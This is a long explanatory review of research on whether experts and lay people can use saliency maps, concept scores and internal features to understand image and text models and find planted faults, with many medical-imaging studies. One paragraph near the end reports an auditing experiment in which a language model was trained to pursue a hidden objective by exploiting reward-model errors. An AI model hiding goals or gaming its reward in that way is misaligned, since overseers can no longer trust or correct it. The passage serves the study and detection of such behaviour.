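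Radiographers saw an abnormality in 144 responses. The heatmap did not overlap with the radiographer's marks at all in 66 of these (45.8%), overlapped with some of them in 46, and covered all of them in only 32. Yet the AI's diagnosis matched the radiographers' majority verdict on 26 of the 30 examinations in the study, so the AI often reached the same answer as the experts even though its heatmap highlighted a different area.

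Such a mismatch may mean that the model relied on something other than the injury, in which case the map correctly revealed a problem. It may also mean that the model did use the injury but Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong area. A radiographer cannot tell which happened by looking at the map.

The experts' judgments were also an imperfect standard. The images had no established diagnoses, so the researchers treated the radiographers' majority verdict as the truth. On the six examinations that all 12 people judged, their agreement was only 0.228, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Image quality may have contributed to the low agreement, since the radiographers rated it only 3.1 out of 5 on average.

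The AI rarely changed these experts' minds. They said they would change their diagnosis in only 2 of 216 responses, and that they might in another 35. Radiographers trusted the AI more when its heatmap agreed with their own marks (a correlation of about 0.58) and when its diagnosis agreed with theirs (about 0.37). This is reasonable if the expert is usually right, but it also means a heatmap has the least influence when it points to something the expert missed.

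Doctors may want a heatmap to show more than the location of a tumour. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), six neurosurgeons rated how closely heatmaps of brain tumours matched their clinical judgement. An MRI examination includes several kinds of scan, and the surgeons prioritised particular ones depending on the task. They expected a heatmap to show which scans affected the AI's prediction, and they wanted it to mark the features inside the tumour that distinguish one grade from another. A heatmap that colours the whole tumour would show that the AI had located it, but would not explain the grade.

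Researchers also measure how much a map overlaps with experts' markings. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of medical imaging, reports a 41% overlap with radiologists' markings of lung nodules for Grad-CAM and 73% for a later version, Grad-CAM++. The review also describes a method that overemphasized bone edges in CT scans, which led to false signs of pneumonia.

High overlap makes a map more plausible to doctors but not necessarily more faithful to the model. If a model has learned to recognise pneumonia from a label in the corner of an X-ray, a developer who chooses the map with the highest overlap could hide that fault.

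Overlap is more useful for checking whether doctors will recognise what a map shows. *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice* (Pe, Bortolotto and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making maps of spinal fractures and found that maps from a generative method overlapped most with clinicians' assessments. The maps were for a system that gives doctors evidence for competing answers and leaves the decision to them. This could help with healthy patients, because the doctor would see the evidence for "no fracture" as well as for "fracture".

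### Does more expertise make a map more useful?

One of the larger experiments on this question, a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues, tested 106 radiologists and 117 doctors from internal and emergency medicine (reviewed in Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*). The participants saw X-rays with or without annotations that explained the advice they received. The annotations made the non-radiologists significantly more accurate (p = 0.042), but the radiologists showed no significant benefit (p = 0.12). The annotations had no meaningful effect on either group's confidence in their diagnoses.

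These results fit the idea that maps mainly help people who don't know where to look, but they are weaker evidence of a difference between the groups than they seem. One result was just statistically significant and the other was not, which could happen even if annotations helped both groups by a similar amount.

Specialists seem better than generalists at combining an AI's advice with their own knowledge. Medical Xpress (2019) reported that in the retinopathy study, general ophthalmologists were less accurate than the model when working alone and matched it with its help. Retina specialists were about as accurate as the model alone and outperformed it with its help. The comparison includes help both with and without heatmaps, so the specialists may have gained from seeing the model's grades and knowing when to reject them, rather than from the heatmaps.

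Less experienced people also change their minds more readily. In the 2025 study by Rainey and colleagues, students reported changing their diagnosis after 23.5% of heatmaps, compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers. After they saw the AI's diagnosis, the figures were 32.7% and 19.3%. Being willing to reconsider helps when the AI is right, but the students' accuracy also fell further than the radiographers' when it was wrong.

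Experience may affect which kind of map works best. *Evidence-based XAI* (Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues, 2024) tested maps on doctors looking for fractures in X-rays of the spine. Two specialists chose 18 images, some easy and some difficult. The study varied the colours of the map and the network layer it came from. A map from an earlier layer picks out smaller anatomical landmarks, while one from a later layer covers broader areas. Some maps used ordinary heatmap colours, and others used a "semantic" scheme in which red or blue showed whether the AI had predicted a fracture.

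Doctors, especially experienced ones, were more accurate with the detailed maps. A doctor who knows the anatomy well may be able to check a small landmark that means little to a beginner. Ordinary colours also led to better diagnoses than the semantic scheme. Famiglini and colleagues report this for all groups, while Müller's review attributes the effect to the less experienced radiologists.

Colour is another case where a sensible preference didn't improve performance. A doctor in an earlier study had suggested that ordinary colours were a poor choice because they didn't show at a glance what the AI had predicted. The semantic colours fixed that problem, but doctors made better diagnoses without them. The experiment only compared kinds of map, so it doesn't show whether the best one would help doctors more than the AI's diagnosis alone.

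Few studies of this kind exist. The study by Famiglini and colleagues was the only one in Müller's review that examined the role of domain expertise. In medicine, many papers on explanations don't involve users. For *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) examined 274 papers on healthcare applications. They rejected 84 because they had no evaluation with users, and another 18 because the participants had no relevant knowledge, for example people without medical training who judged predictions of breast cancer. After other exclusions, 82 papers remained.

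Studies need to test real practitioners, but they also need to test them in realistic conditions. Famiglini and colleagues rank evidence on a ten-level scale, with reviews of several experiments at the top and expert opinion at the bottom. A randomised experiment in which practitioners judge past cases in a laboratory, where a missed fracture has no consequences for anyone, is at level 4. The same kind of experiment with new patients in a real workplace ranks higher, at level 2.

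### Preference, trust and time

Doctors often say they want explanations, but heatmaps are not always the kind they want. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians and medical students about AI diagnoses of chest X-rays. Of these, 88% agreed that it was important for an AI to explain its diagnosis. Participants rated eight kinds of explanation, and a diagnosis with no explanation, on four qualities. The table gives some of the average ratings, out of 5.

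| | Easy to understand | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the finding, with a written report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |
| Written report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Box around the finding | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |

The box with a written report got the highest ratings for every quality. Participants rated the heatmap lower than no explanation on every quality except completeness. Wagner and Schlippe think the report did well partly because doctors are used to reading such reports. A box also resembles the marks a person would make, and it has a clear edge, whereas a heatmap leaves the reader to decide how much of the faint colour matters.

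Participants still made mistakes with their favourite explanation. For each kind of explanation, they saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis. Across all kinds, half of the participants trusted the incorrect diagnoses. Participants made the most wrong diagnoses with heatmaps, but even with the box and report, 32% of their diagnoses were wrong and another 20% were partly wrong.

The comparison between explanations is less reliable than the overall warning about false diagnoses. Each kind of explanation had only one correct and one incorrect example, so a difficult X-ray could make an explanation look worse than it was. Nobody timed the participants, so the speed ratings reflect what they expected. The participants had medical training, but only 12% worked in radiology and 15% were still students, so radiologists might answer differently.

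Radiologists may also choose a simple explanation because it takes less effort. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists tried simulated tools for judging how far a cancer had spread. They were more likely to adopt a tool with any of the explanations than one without. Many felt the two more detailed kinds weren't worth the effort of interpreting. They found the simplest kind less informative but liked how easily it fitted into their work, and they wanted to choose the level of detail themselves.

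Heatmaps appeal to some medical users. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, 20 participants rated the usefulness of Grad-CAM at 3 or more out of 5, and six rated it lower. Supporters said the maps helped them focus on critical areas or confirm what they suspected. Critics worried about inaccurate explanations and being biased by them. Both groups could be right, because a map that confirms a user's suspicion is reassuring whether or not the suspicion is correct.

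Explanations often increase doctors' trust, but this helps only if the AI is trustworthy. Of the ten studies that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed, five found that explanations increased clinicians' trust, three found no significant effect, and two found that explanations could raise or lower it. In Evans and colleagues' study of saliency maps, 70% of the pathologists agreed that the explanations had increased their trust.

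The review also describes research by Naiseh and colleagues on doctors and pharmacists who used AI to help with cancer prescriptions. The tools used tabular data, so their explanations were not heatmaps. Participants were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. Some participants skipped the explanations because reading them delayed the decision or seemed redundant. Several said they would be reluctant to use the tool because some decisions took so much effort to understand.

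## Can experts find a model's faults with explanations?

Explanations can help experts find a model's faults, mainly when the fault is visible in the input and the expert already suspects it. People who don't know what to look for may notice that a saliency map looks odd but still hesitate to reject the model. In most of the experiments, researchers planted a fault in a model and checked whether people noticed it. Some experiments tested crowd workers or groups with mixed experience, so only part of the evidence is about experts.

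### How practitioners look for a fault

In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) watched 18 machine-learning practitioners search for faults in a classifier of ten bird species. In the study's scenario, participants had to decide whether a company could release the classifier. The researchers had planted several faults. For example, every training photograph of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus and no other training photograph did, so the classifier learned to identify the species by the cactus.

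The researchers had also interviewed practitioners about how they work. A typical search goes roughly like this:

1. Gather failures. Practitioners check the accuracy for each class and which classes the model confuses. Developers interviewed for *Industry Practitioners Perspectives on AI Model Quality* (2024) likewise isolate "bad cases", such as clearly irrelevant search results, before using explanations to find the cause.
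2. Inspect the maps. They open the misclassified photographs and compare their saliency maps with those of correctly classified ones.
3. Form a hypothesis. One map might suggest that the model recognises woodpeckers by the cactus.
4. Test it on more data. If the model misses woodpeckers that have no cactus and sees woodpeckers wherever there is one, the hypothesis holds up.
5. Change the data or the model. In this case, the obvious fix is to add photographs of woodpeckers without cacti and train the model again.

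Step 4 is slow when each map covers only one photograph, so Balayn and colleagues' tool also summarised the maps. Crowd workers had described what the maps marked, and the tool counted how often a concept such as "cactus" appeared with each prediction. Participants could also search for all images containing a particular concept.

Two-thirds of the practitioners found faults. The researchers gave one point for each fault with a suitable fix and half a point for each fault without one. Participants scored 3.5 points on average, and some experienced ones scored as many as seven.

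Every participant had the full tool, so the study can't show how many faults practitioners would have found from the photographs alone. After participants had explored freely, the researchers asked them about four specific failures, which practitioners at work would have to find for themselves. Participants only had to propose fixes, not test them, so we don't know whether the fixes would have worked.

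### What practitioners find hard

Participants in Balayn and colleagues' study did not think to look for faults in how the classifier reached correct answers until the researchers nudged them. One such fault was that the classifier recognised a duck, the hooded merganser, by the water around it. This gave the right answer on the test photographs, so a search that starts with wrong answers is likely to miss faults of this kind.

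Participants also found rare failures difficult to explain. The classifier mistook a single lesser goldfinch for a hairy woodpecker, and only two participants, both very experienced with image models, suggested a plausible cause. Others wanted more examples to compare. Less experienced participants considered some rare failures not worth investigating, although an error that is rare in the test data can still do harm.

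Some participants with little experience of image models didn't know where to start. But even among the seven most experienced participants, three identified fewer than two faults, because they did not want to look for faults by examining what the model had learned.

Balayn and colleagues also report that confirmation bias led some people to identify the wrong fault. When a map fits their suspicion, people are tempted to stop searching, even though the same map may fit several other explanations. Looking for cases that would contradict the suspicion, such as a correctly classified woodpecker without a cactus, tests it better than collecting more maps that fit it.

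Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*, interviewed five engineers who use saliency maps at work. All five valued the maps for judging whether a model would work well on new images, but found checking them exhausting. One wanted to check every map but usually had time only for some of the misclassified images. Another, whose model had more than 4,000 classes, could examine only a few major ones.

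The engineers often relied on "gut feeling" to decide whether an odd map revealed a real pattern or was noise. One compared judging a model by a few maps to cherry picking, because nothing showed how much a problem mattered across the whole dataset.

Engineers also couldn't always fix the faults they found. One described maps that were clearly unreasonable but didn't show what to change. Another had added training images to balance out a class the model kept getting wrong, but the results were disappointing.

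Sun and colleagues built a tool, DeepFuse, to make this easier. It uses an object detector to list the objects the maps cover. For a classifier that sorts people by gender, these might include neckties or bicycles. The engineer marks which objects are relevant and corrects the maps that cover the wrong ones. Further training then adjusts the model to predict accurately and to produce maps closer to the corrected ones. In a two-day test, all 12 experienced engineers ended up with a more accurate model and more reasonable maps than existing techniques produced.

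The gain in accuracy is better evidence than the improved maps, because the training aimed directly at improving the maps. The detector also recognises only 80 types of object, so its list would leave out a fault such as a blurred background.

People can miss a fault even when the explanations contain evidence of it. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes an experiment by Kaur and colleagues on a model of people's incomes. The researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the adults who earned more than $50,000 with the average age, 38. Only 4 of 11 users mentioned this problem, and 3 mentioned another planted fault, redundant inputs. In a simulation, an algorithm could detect the false ages from the same kinds of explanation, but not when it had only a few cases.

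### Can people tell what a model relied on?

Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, ran one of the most successful tests with a planted fault. They trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The classifier had got two of the ten wrong, a husky in the snow and a wolf without snow.

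Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, which showed patches of snow, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Nobody had told them what the fault was. However, they all saw the photographs without explanations first, so some of the change may have come from looking a second time. The classifier's mistakes on two of the ten photographs also revealed the fault.

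Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, argue that many experiments make explanations look too useful by showing people only cases that contain the fault. In practice, someone has to find those cases first. To demonstrate the problem, they removed every negative film review containing the word "movie" from a training set. The word misled the resulting model, whose accuracy on test reviews containing it fell to 47.5%, no better than guessing.

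Fewer than 3.3% of the reviews contained the word. Someone who inspects ten reviews at random therefore has at most about a 29% chance of seeing it even once:

$$1 - (1 - 0.033)^{10} \approx 0.29$$

Experts would probably need to see a fault several times before suspecting a pattern. Even an explanation that shows the fault clearly is of little use to them if they never open the review it explains.

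Even when researchers choose the images, people may not be able to tell what a model relied on. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption printed on each. In some training sets the caption always matched the picture, and in others it was random. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out whether each network relied on the image or the caption.

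Fifty crowd workers looked at saliency maps made with integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, four pictures at a time, and rated how important the image and the caption were to the model. The maps led them to the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Workers were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one type of map led them to the right answer, the other did not.

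The displays may explain some of the difference between the two experiments. LIME's display left only the snow visible. The maps in Kim and colleagues' study scored individual pixels, so a viewer had to judge by eye whether the marks on the cab added up to more than the marks on the word. The participants also differed, since Ribeiro and colleagues tested machine learning students.

Kim and colleagues proposed a different approach, TCAV, which tests a concept that the user chooses. To ask whether a model uses stripes to recognise zebras, the user collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures. The method trains a simple classifier to separate the activations that the two sets produce in one layer. This gives a direction $v$ in the activations that stands for "striped". For a picture $x$ with activations $f(x)$, the method then calculates how much the zebra score $h$ would rise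 if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive. Even a random set of pictures produces a direction, so the researchers repeat the procedure with different random pictures and discard concepts whose scores are inconsistent.

In the caption experiment, these scores closely matched what the networks relied on, but Kim and colleagues did not test whether crowd workers could interpret them. They did show a doctor the method's results for a model that grades diabetic eye disease. The model gave weight to one kind of aneurysm when it graded an eye's disease as mild, although doctors associate that sign with a more severe grade. The model did often grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor said she would like to tell it to give the sign less weight. This is only one example, but it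 shows how an expert could connect a concept to an error.

### Why maps reveal a background but not a wrong label

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues compared several types of fault. In one test, they placed every bird in the training images in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The model learned the backgrounds so well that it classified 97% of pictures showing only sky or bamboo as the animal paired with that background. In another test, they gave 10% of the training images the wrong label.

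The maps from 13 of the 15 methods revealed the backgrounds. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the background, using a similarity scale on which identical pictures score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. Those 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1.

The wrong labels barely changed the maps. For each mislabelled image, the researchers compared the faulty model's map with the map from a model that had learned the right label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all the methods.

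The difference arises because, as Müller noted, a map shows which part of an image a model uses but not how the model uses it. The map changes if a model relies on the sky instead of the bird, but a model that has learned to label a particular bird as a dog may still rely on the bird, so its map hardly changes.

Some saliency maps barely depend on the model. In experiments, replacing the weights in a network's upper layers with random numbers left maps from guided backpropagation and similar methods nearly unchanged, so these maps look equally sensible whether or not the network works.

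In the study, 54 people also played the role of quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and maps, and rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives some of the median ratings.

| Model | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
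| No planted fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People rejected the model trained with wrong labels most firmly because they could see that its predictions were wrong, even though its maps looked normal. They rejected models with randomised weights, and models given images of unfamiliar dog breeds, for the same reason. When the model relied on the background, most people noticed that the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but their ratings varied more and some still recommended the model.

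The people who failed to reject the model had seen the evidence but did not treat it as decisive. They may not have known whether an odd map meant a faulty model or just a poor map.

Idahl and colleagues point out that developers don't need explanations to find faults that make predictions wrong, because ordinary accuracy tests reveal them. Explanations matter more when a model gets the right answer for the wrong reason, and these participants were least sure in those cases. The tests also used images of dogs, which most people can recognise. People might rely more on the maps when they can't judge the predictions themselves, as with an unfamiliar kind of medical scan.

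### Known and unknown faults

Telling people what fault to look for makes some explanations more useful, though by less than one might expect. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned some participants, chosen at random, about irrelevant signals the model might be using.

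Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or only the predictions. The table shows the median recommendation, again on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
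| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores clearly rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, the explanations lowered the median rating for the faulty model from 4 to 3. But 3 is neutral, and people shown influential training images gave the sound model the same rating. Such a rating would be a weak signal for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

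The researchers' other tests suggest why unknown faults are so hard to find. They added a hospital's tag to every hand X-ray of a child who hadn't reached puberty, then trained a model to estimate bone age from hand X-rays. The maps could reveal this fault only on X-rays with the tag, where they marked it. An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag has no reason to choose those X-rays.

TCAV has a similar limitation because someone has to name the concept before the method can test it. Its scores for ordinary medical concepts did not show that a model relied on the tag.

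Explanations can fail even when people are warned what to look for. When the planted signal was a blurred background, both the maps and TCAV had difficulty revealing it, even when the researchers tested for it directly. On tagged X-rays, the maps tended to mark the tag even when the model did not use it, so they could seem to confirm a suspicion about the tag when the model was sound.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports a more positive result, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown faults. It compares explanations from faulty models with those from sound ones. If they differ, the explanations contain some information about the fault. But developers rarely have a sound copy of their model for comparison, and a person looking at one map may learn nothing from a difference that a computer can measure.

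### Adding concepts to the map

A map may be easier to judge if it also shows what the model detected in the marked region. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, developed a method that does this, known as CRP. It builds on an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the score for a class and passes it back through the network. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$ and total input $z_j$, of which unit $i$ supplied $z_{ij}$, then unit $i$ receives

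$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

For example, a unit that supplied 30% of the input gets 30% of the relevance. The relevance that reaches the pixels forms an ordinary saliency map. CRP instead passes back only the relevance that goes through one chosen internal feature, so each feature gets its own map. It also shows images in which that feature mattered most to a prediction. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a type of woodpecker, an ordinary map marked mainly the head. CRP separated features that the researchers described as a red spot, black eyes, and dots on the body.

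The researchers tested whether people could tell if a classifier had been influenced by a thick black border around its images. They used one classifier that had learned to use the border and one that had not. The participants were crowd workers who were not required to know anything about AI. Each person saw explanations from one method, with 25 people per method, and knew that the border was the suspected fault.

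| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People were most accurate with CRP explanations, followed by Grad-CAM. Those who saw integrated gradients did little better than guessing, yet they were the most confident, at about 77%. People rated the maps from integrated gradients and LRP as the clearest and the CRP explanations as the least clear, even though CRP helped them most.

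With every method, people were better at recognising the fault than at recognising a sound model. Even with CRP, they wrongly blamed the border more than a quarter of the time. Knowing about the border probably made them more likely to see it in the explanations.

These participants were non-experts, so the experiment shows that people without expertise can benefit from detailed explanations, at least when they have a single yes-or-no question to answer. It can't show whether CRP helps people find faults they don't already suspect. The CRP group saw both separate maps and example images, so either could account for the improvement.

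### Audits with internal features

An investigator can use a network's internal features to trace a fault from one prediction to others. Achtibat and colleagues showed this in a standard network trained on ImageNet. A saliency map for a photograph of a safe marked a band across the middle, where there was a watermark. They identified the features that responded to the watermark and found that the network used them to detect written characters.

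They then switched off the 20 most relevant features one by one. The network became less confident that the picture showed a safe, but the watermark was not essential to its answer. They searched for other images in which one of the features mattered and found similar watermarks in several more classes, including whistles, mops and can openers. The same feature helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting it could have damaged predictions unrelated to watermarks.

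A saliency map was enough to find the watermark on the safe. The feature showed how far the problem extended and why a simple fix could backfire. However, the people who did this search had developed the method, so their success doesn't show how well other experts would do.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* reports a pilot study with five doctoral students who worked on explaining machine-learning models. They used a tool called SAEfarer to explore the news classifier described earlier. For each sparse autoencoder feature, the tool finds all the articles that activate it and calculates how often the classifier makes a particular error on them. For example, a user can rank features by the share of their articles that are about science or technology but are labeled "business" by the classifier.

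After a tutorial and some practice, each student had 30 minutes to explore. They generally found the rankings helpful and rated the tool's usability at 79 out of 100 on average. They found features with high error rates, but because the tool showed only short extracts from articles, they couldn't always tell whether the classifier or the article's label in the dataset was wrong.

Some features had no clear meaning, and others behaved differently when students tried to reproduce an example. The words around an extract can affect a feature, so copying only the extract into the tool could give a different result. One student thought the quality of the features would limit what the tool could do. Several wanted to examine groups of features together, because they often learned too little from a single one.

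The rankings show only that a feature appears alongside an error. To find out whether it contributes to the error, an investigator would have to change the feature and see whether the prediction changes, as Achtibat and colleagues did with the watermark. The students also had no planted fault to find. Nobody explored the classifier without the features, so the students might have noticed the same patterns just by reading the misclassified articles.

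One experiment came closer to a real audit, in which investigators don't know what is wrong. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). They first taught it about errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors, and it also exploited others that this training had not rewarded.

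Four teams who knew nothing about the objective investigated the model. Three uncovered it, using methods that included sparse autoencoder features, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its answers, did not uncover the objective.

Reading outputs was therefore not enough for that team, but the result doesn't show that the other teams succeeded because of the features. Those teams had access to the training data as well as the model's internals, and four teams are too few to rule out differences in skill or luck. Features could plausibly help by suggesting what to search for in the training data. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to give every team the outputs and the training data, but only some teams the features.

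## How well do people understand a model's internal features?

After seeing good examples of what an internal feature responds to, people can usually tell which of two very different images activates it more. Experts have done no better at this than lay people. Predicting how active a feature will be in each part of an image seems to be harder. Language models do most of the rating of sparse autoencoder features, and only a few small studies have tested people on them.

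Researchers mainly use two tests, both forms of forward simulation. In a forced-choice test, participants see a feature's explanation and two new images, and choose the image they think activates the feature more. Suppose the explanation consists of photographs of zebras, awnings and pedestrian crossings, and the new images show a striped shirt and a bowl of soup. A participant who has noticed the stripes picks the shirt. The score is the percentage of correct choices.

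Guessing gives 50%, so scores look higher than people's understanding. If a participant knows the answer for a share $k$ of the pairs and guesses the rest, the expected score is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2}$$

Someone who scores 80% may therefore have known the answer for only 60% of the pairs.

In a simulation test, participants predict the activations themselves, and researchers correlate the predictions with the true values. Suppose that four patches of an image have true activations $t$ of 2, 1, 0 and 0, and that a participant's predictions $p$ are 2, 0, 1 and 0. Both sets average 0.75, and their correlation is

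$$r = \frac{\sum_i (t_i - \bar{t})(p_i - \bar{p})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i - \bar{t})^2 \, \sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2}} = \frac{1.75}{2.75} \approx 0.64$$

Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions unrelated to the truth score about 0. The correlation does not depend on scale, so a participant who predicted twice the true value for every patch would also score 1.

### Natural and synthetic images

The best-known forced-choice study compared two kinds of example image. One kind is the feature visualisation, a synthetic image whose pixels a program adjusts until the feature is as active as possible. Without constraints, the result looks like noise, so researchers add rules that make it look more natural. Supporters argue that such an image can show more precisely what a feature responds to, because it doesn't have to look like anything in the real world.

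*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this claim on feature maps from Inception V1, an older ImageNet classifier. Participants saw synthetic images or ordinary photographs that strongly activated a feature map, usually alongside others that barely activated it. They then chose which of two new photographs also strongly activated the feature map. The two photographs came from opposite ends of the feature map's activation range, and participants learned the right answer after each choice.

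| Reference images | Correct with photographs | Correct with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment (10 people) | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment (23 people) | 91% | 72% |
| One strong, second experiment | 73% | 64% |

People did little better than guessing without any references, so the synthetic images helped, but photographs helped more. In the first experiment, assuming people either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it for 84% of the pairs with photographs and 64% with synthetic images. With photographs, they were also more often very confident, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster.

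Photographs had an advantage in this test because the new images were also photographs. A participant could sometimes choose correctly by noticing a general resemblance, without working out which property mattered. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a model handles natural images, so a test should measure that. This is a good reason to prefer photographs for predicting a feature's response to other photographs, but it doesn't show whether people who chose correctly could have named the pattern. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right image.

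The easier feature maps tended to respond to clear shapes or parts of objects, while the reference images for the harder ones varied widely or had no obvious theme. Participants did only slightly better with hand-picked feature maps than with random ones, and the difference was not significant. This comparison matters because published papers often show hand-picked features, which might be unusually easy to understand.

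Participants' opinions of the synthetic images varied widely. On average, they rated the images neither intuitive nor unintuitive, and a few called them exhausting. Yet the same kind of image let people choose correctly much more often than chance, so a developer who relied on the ratings would have underestimated how informative the images were.

### Do experts understand features better?

Borowski and colleagues also used the second experiment to compare lay participants with experts, defined as people familiar with feature visualisation or at least with convolutional networks. They had expected a difference but found no significant one (p = 0.44). Both groups did better with photographs. The researchers suggest that future studies could recruit larger numbers of lay people instead of a few experts.

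That advice is sensible for this kind of task, because matching a striped shirt to a set of striped objects takes good eyesight and attention. Knowing how a convolutional network works doesn't help a person work out which pattern a particular feature map has learned. Participants also got feedback after every choice, which probably helped those who had never seen such images.

The experiment divided only 23 people between two groups, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Participants also received a feature, its best examples and a clear question, while an engineer looking for a fault has to decide which features to examine and what to test next. Experience may matter more in this harder work.

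### What the strongest examples hide

A feature's strongest examples can give the wrong idea of what it usually does. Suppose a collection of 50,000 images includes 40 fire engines, each of which activates a feature at about 9. Another 2,000 images contain other red objects, such as strawberries, which activate it at about 4. A reader who sees only the nine strongest examples sees nine fire engines and concludes that the feature detects them. But the other red objects account for 96% of the feature's total activation, contributing 8,000 compared with 360 from the fire engines.

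A forced-choice test with extreme images won't expose this mistake. The reader will choose correctly between a fire engine and a green field, but for the wrong reason, and will have to guess between a strawberry and a yellow bus. Borowski and colleagues used extreme images to find out how well people could do at best, and they warn that their results may not hold for images with less extreme activations.

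Examples can also be ambiguous when several properties appear together. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, describe pairs of sparse autoencoder features that respond to nearly the same images and regions but stand for different things, such as whether a pattern is present and how dense it is. They built a harder forced-choice test from pairs of images that the model represents similarly overall but that differ strongly in how much they activate the feature. The test used five pairs for each of 1,000 features, and GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model that can view images, took it.

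The table gives the percentage of correct choices for features of one image model, DINOv3, on two of the study's four image collections.

| Explanation | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 74.1 |
| Strongest examples | 66.3 | 74.7 |
| Strongest and weakest examples | 73.0 | 76.9 |
| Strongest and weakest examples, with edited images | 74.8 | 76.2 |

Adding the weakest examples helped considerably with birds. Borowski and colleagues also found that people did better when they saw weak examples as well as strong ones. Weak examples can rule out properties that the strong ones share by accident.

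The edited images in the last row show what happens to a picture when only one feature changes. A patch of the image has activations $h$, to which feature $k$ contributes its own activation $z_k$ times a fixed direction $w_k$. To change the feature by a factor $\gamma$, the method computes

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\, z_k w_k$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the feature's contribution, and setting it to 2 doubles it. A separate network then turns the new activations back into a picture. For one bird feature, the strongest examples left it unclear whether the feature responded to a pale tail, the tail's pose or a bird in flight. When the researchers increased the feature, the tail became whiter, which suggested that the feature responded to the tail's colour.

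The edited images improved accuracy in seven of eight combinations of image collection and model, but by less than two percentage points. When Gu and colleagues checked how single features responded to such edits, the activation moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, so a viewer who sees a tail turn white may wrongly assume that the edit changed the feature as planned.

### Features with gaps

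Even when the examples have a clear theme, the feature may not respond to everything that fits it. A feature whose strongest examples are all harmful requests might stay inactive on many other harmful requests, and someone who sees only the examples can't tell. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens in a language model. They gave another language model 15 extracts that activated a feature and had it write ten similar texts. They then calculated the share of these texts that activated the feature, which they call the feature's sensitivity.

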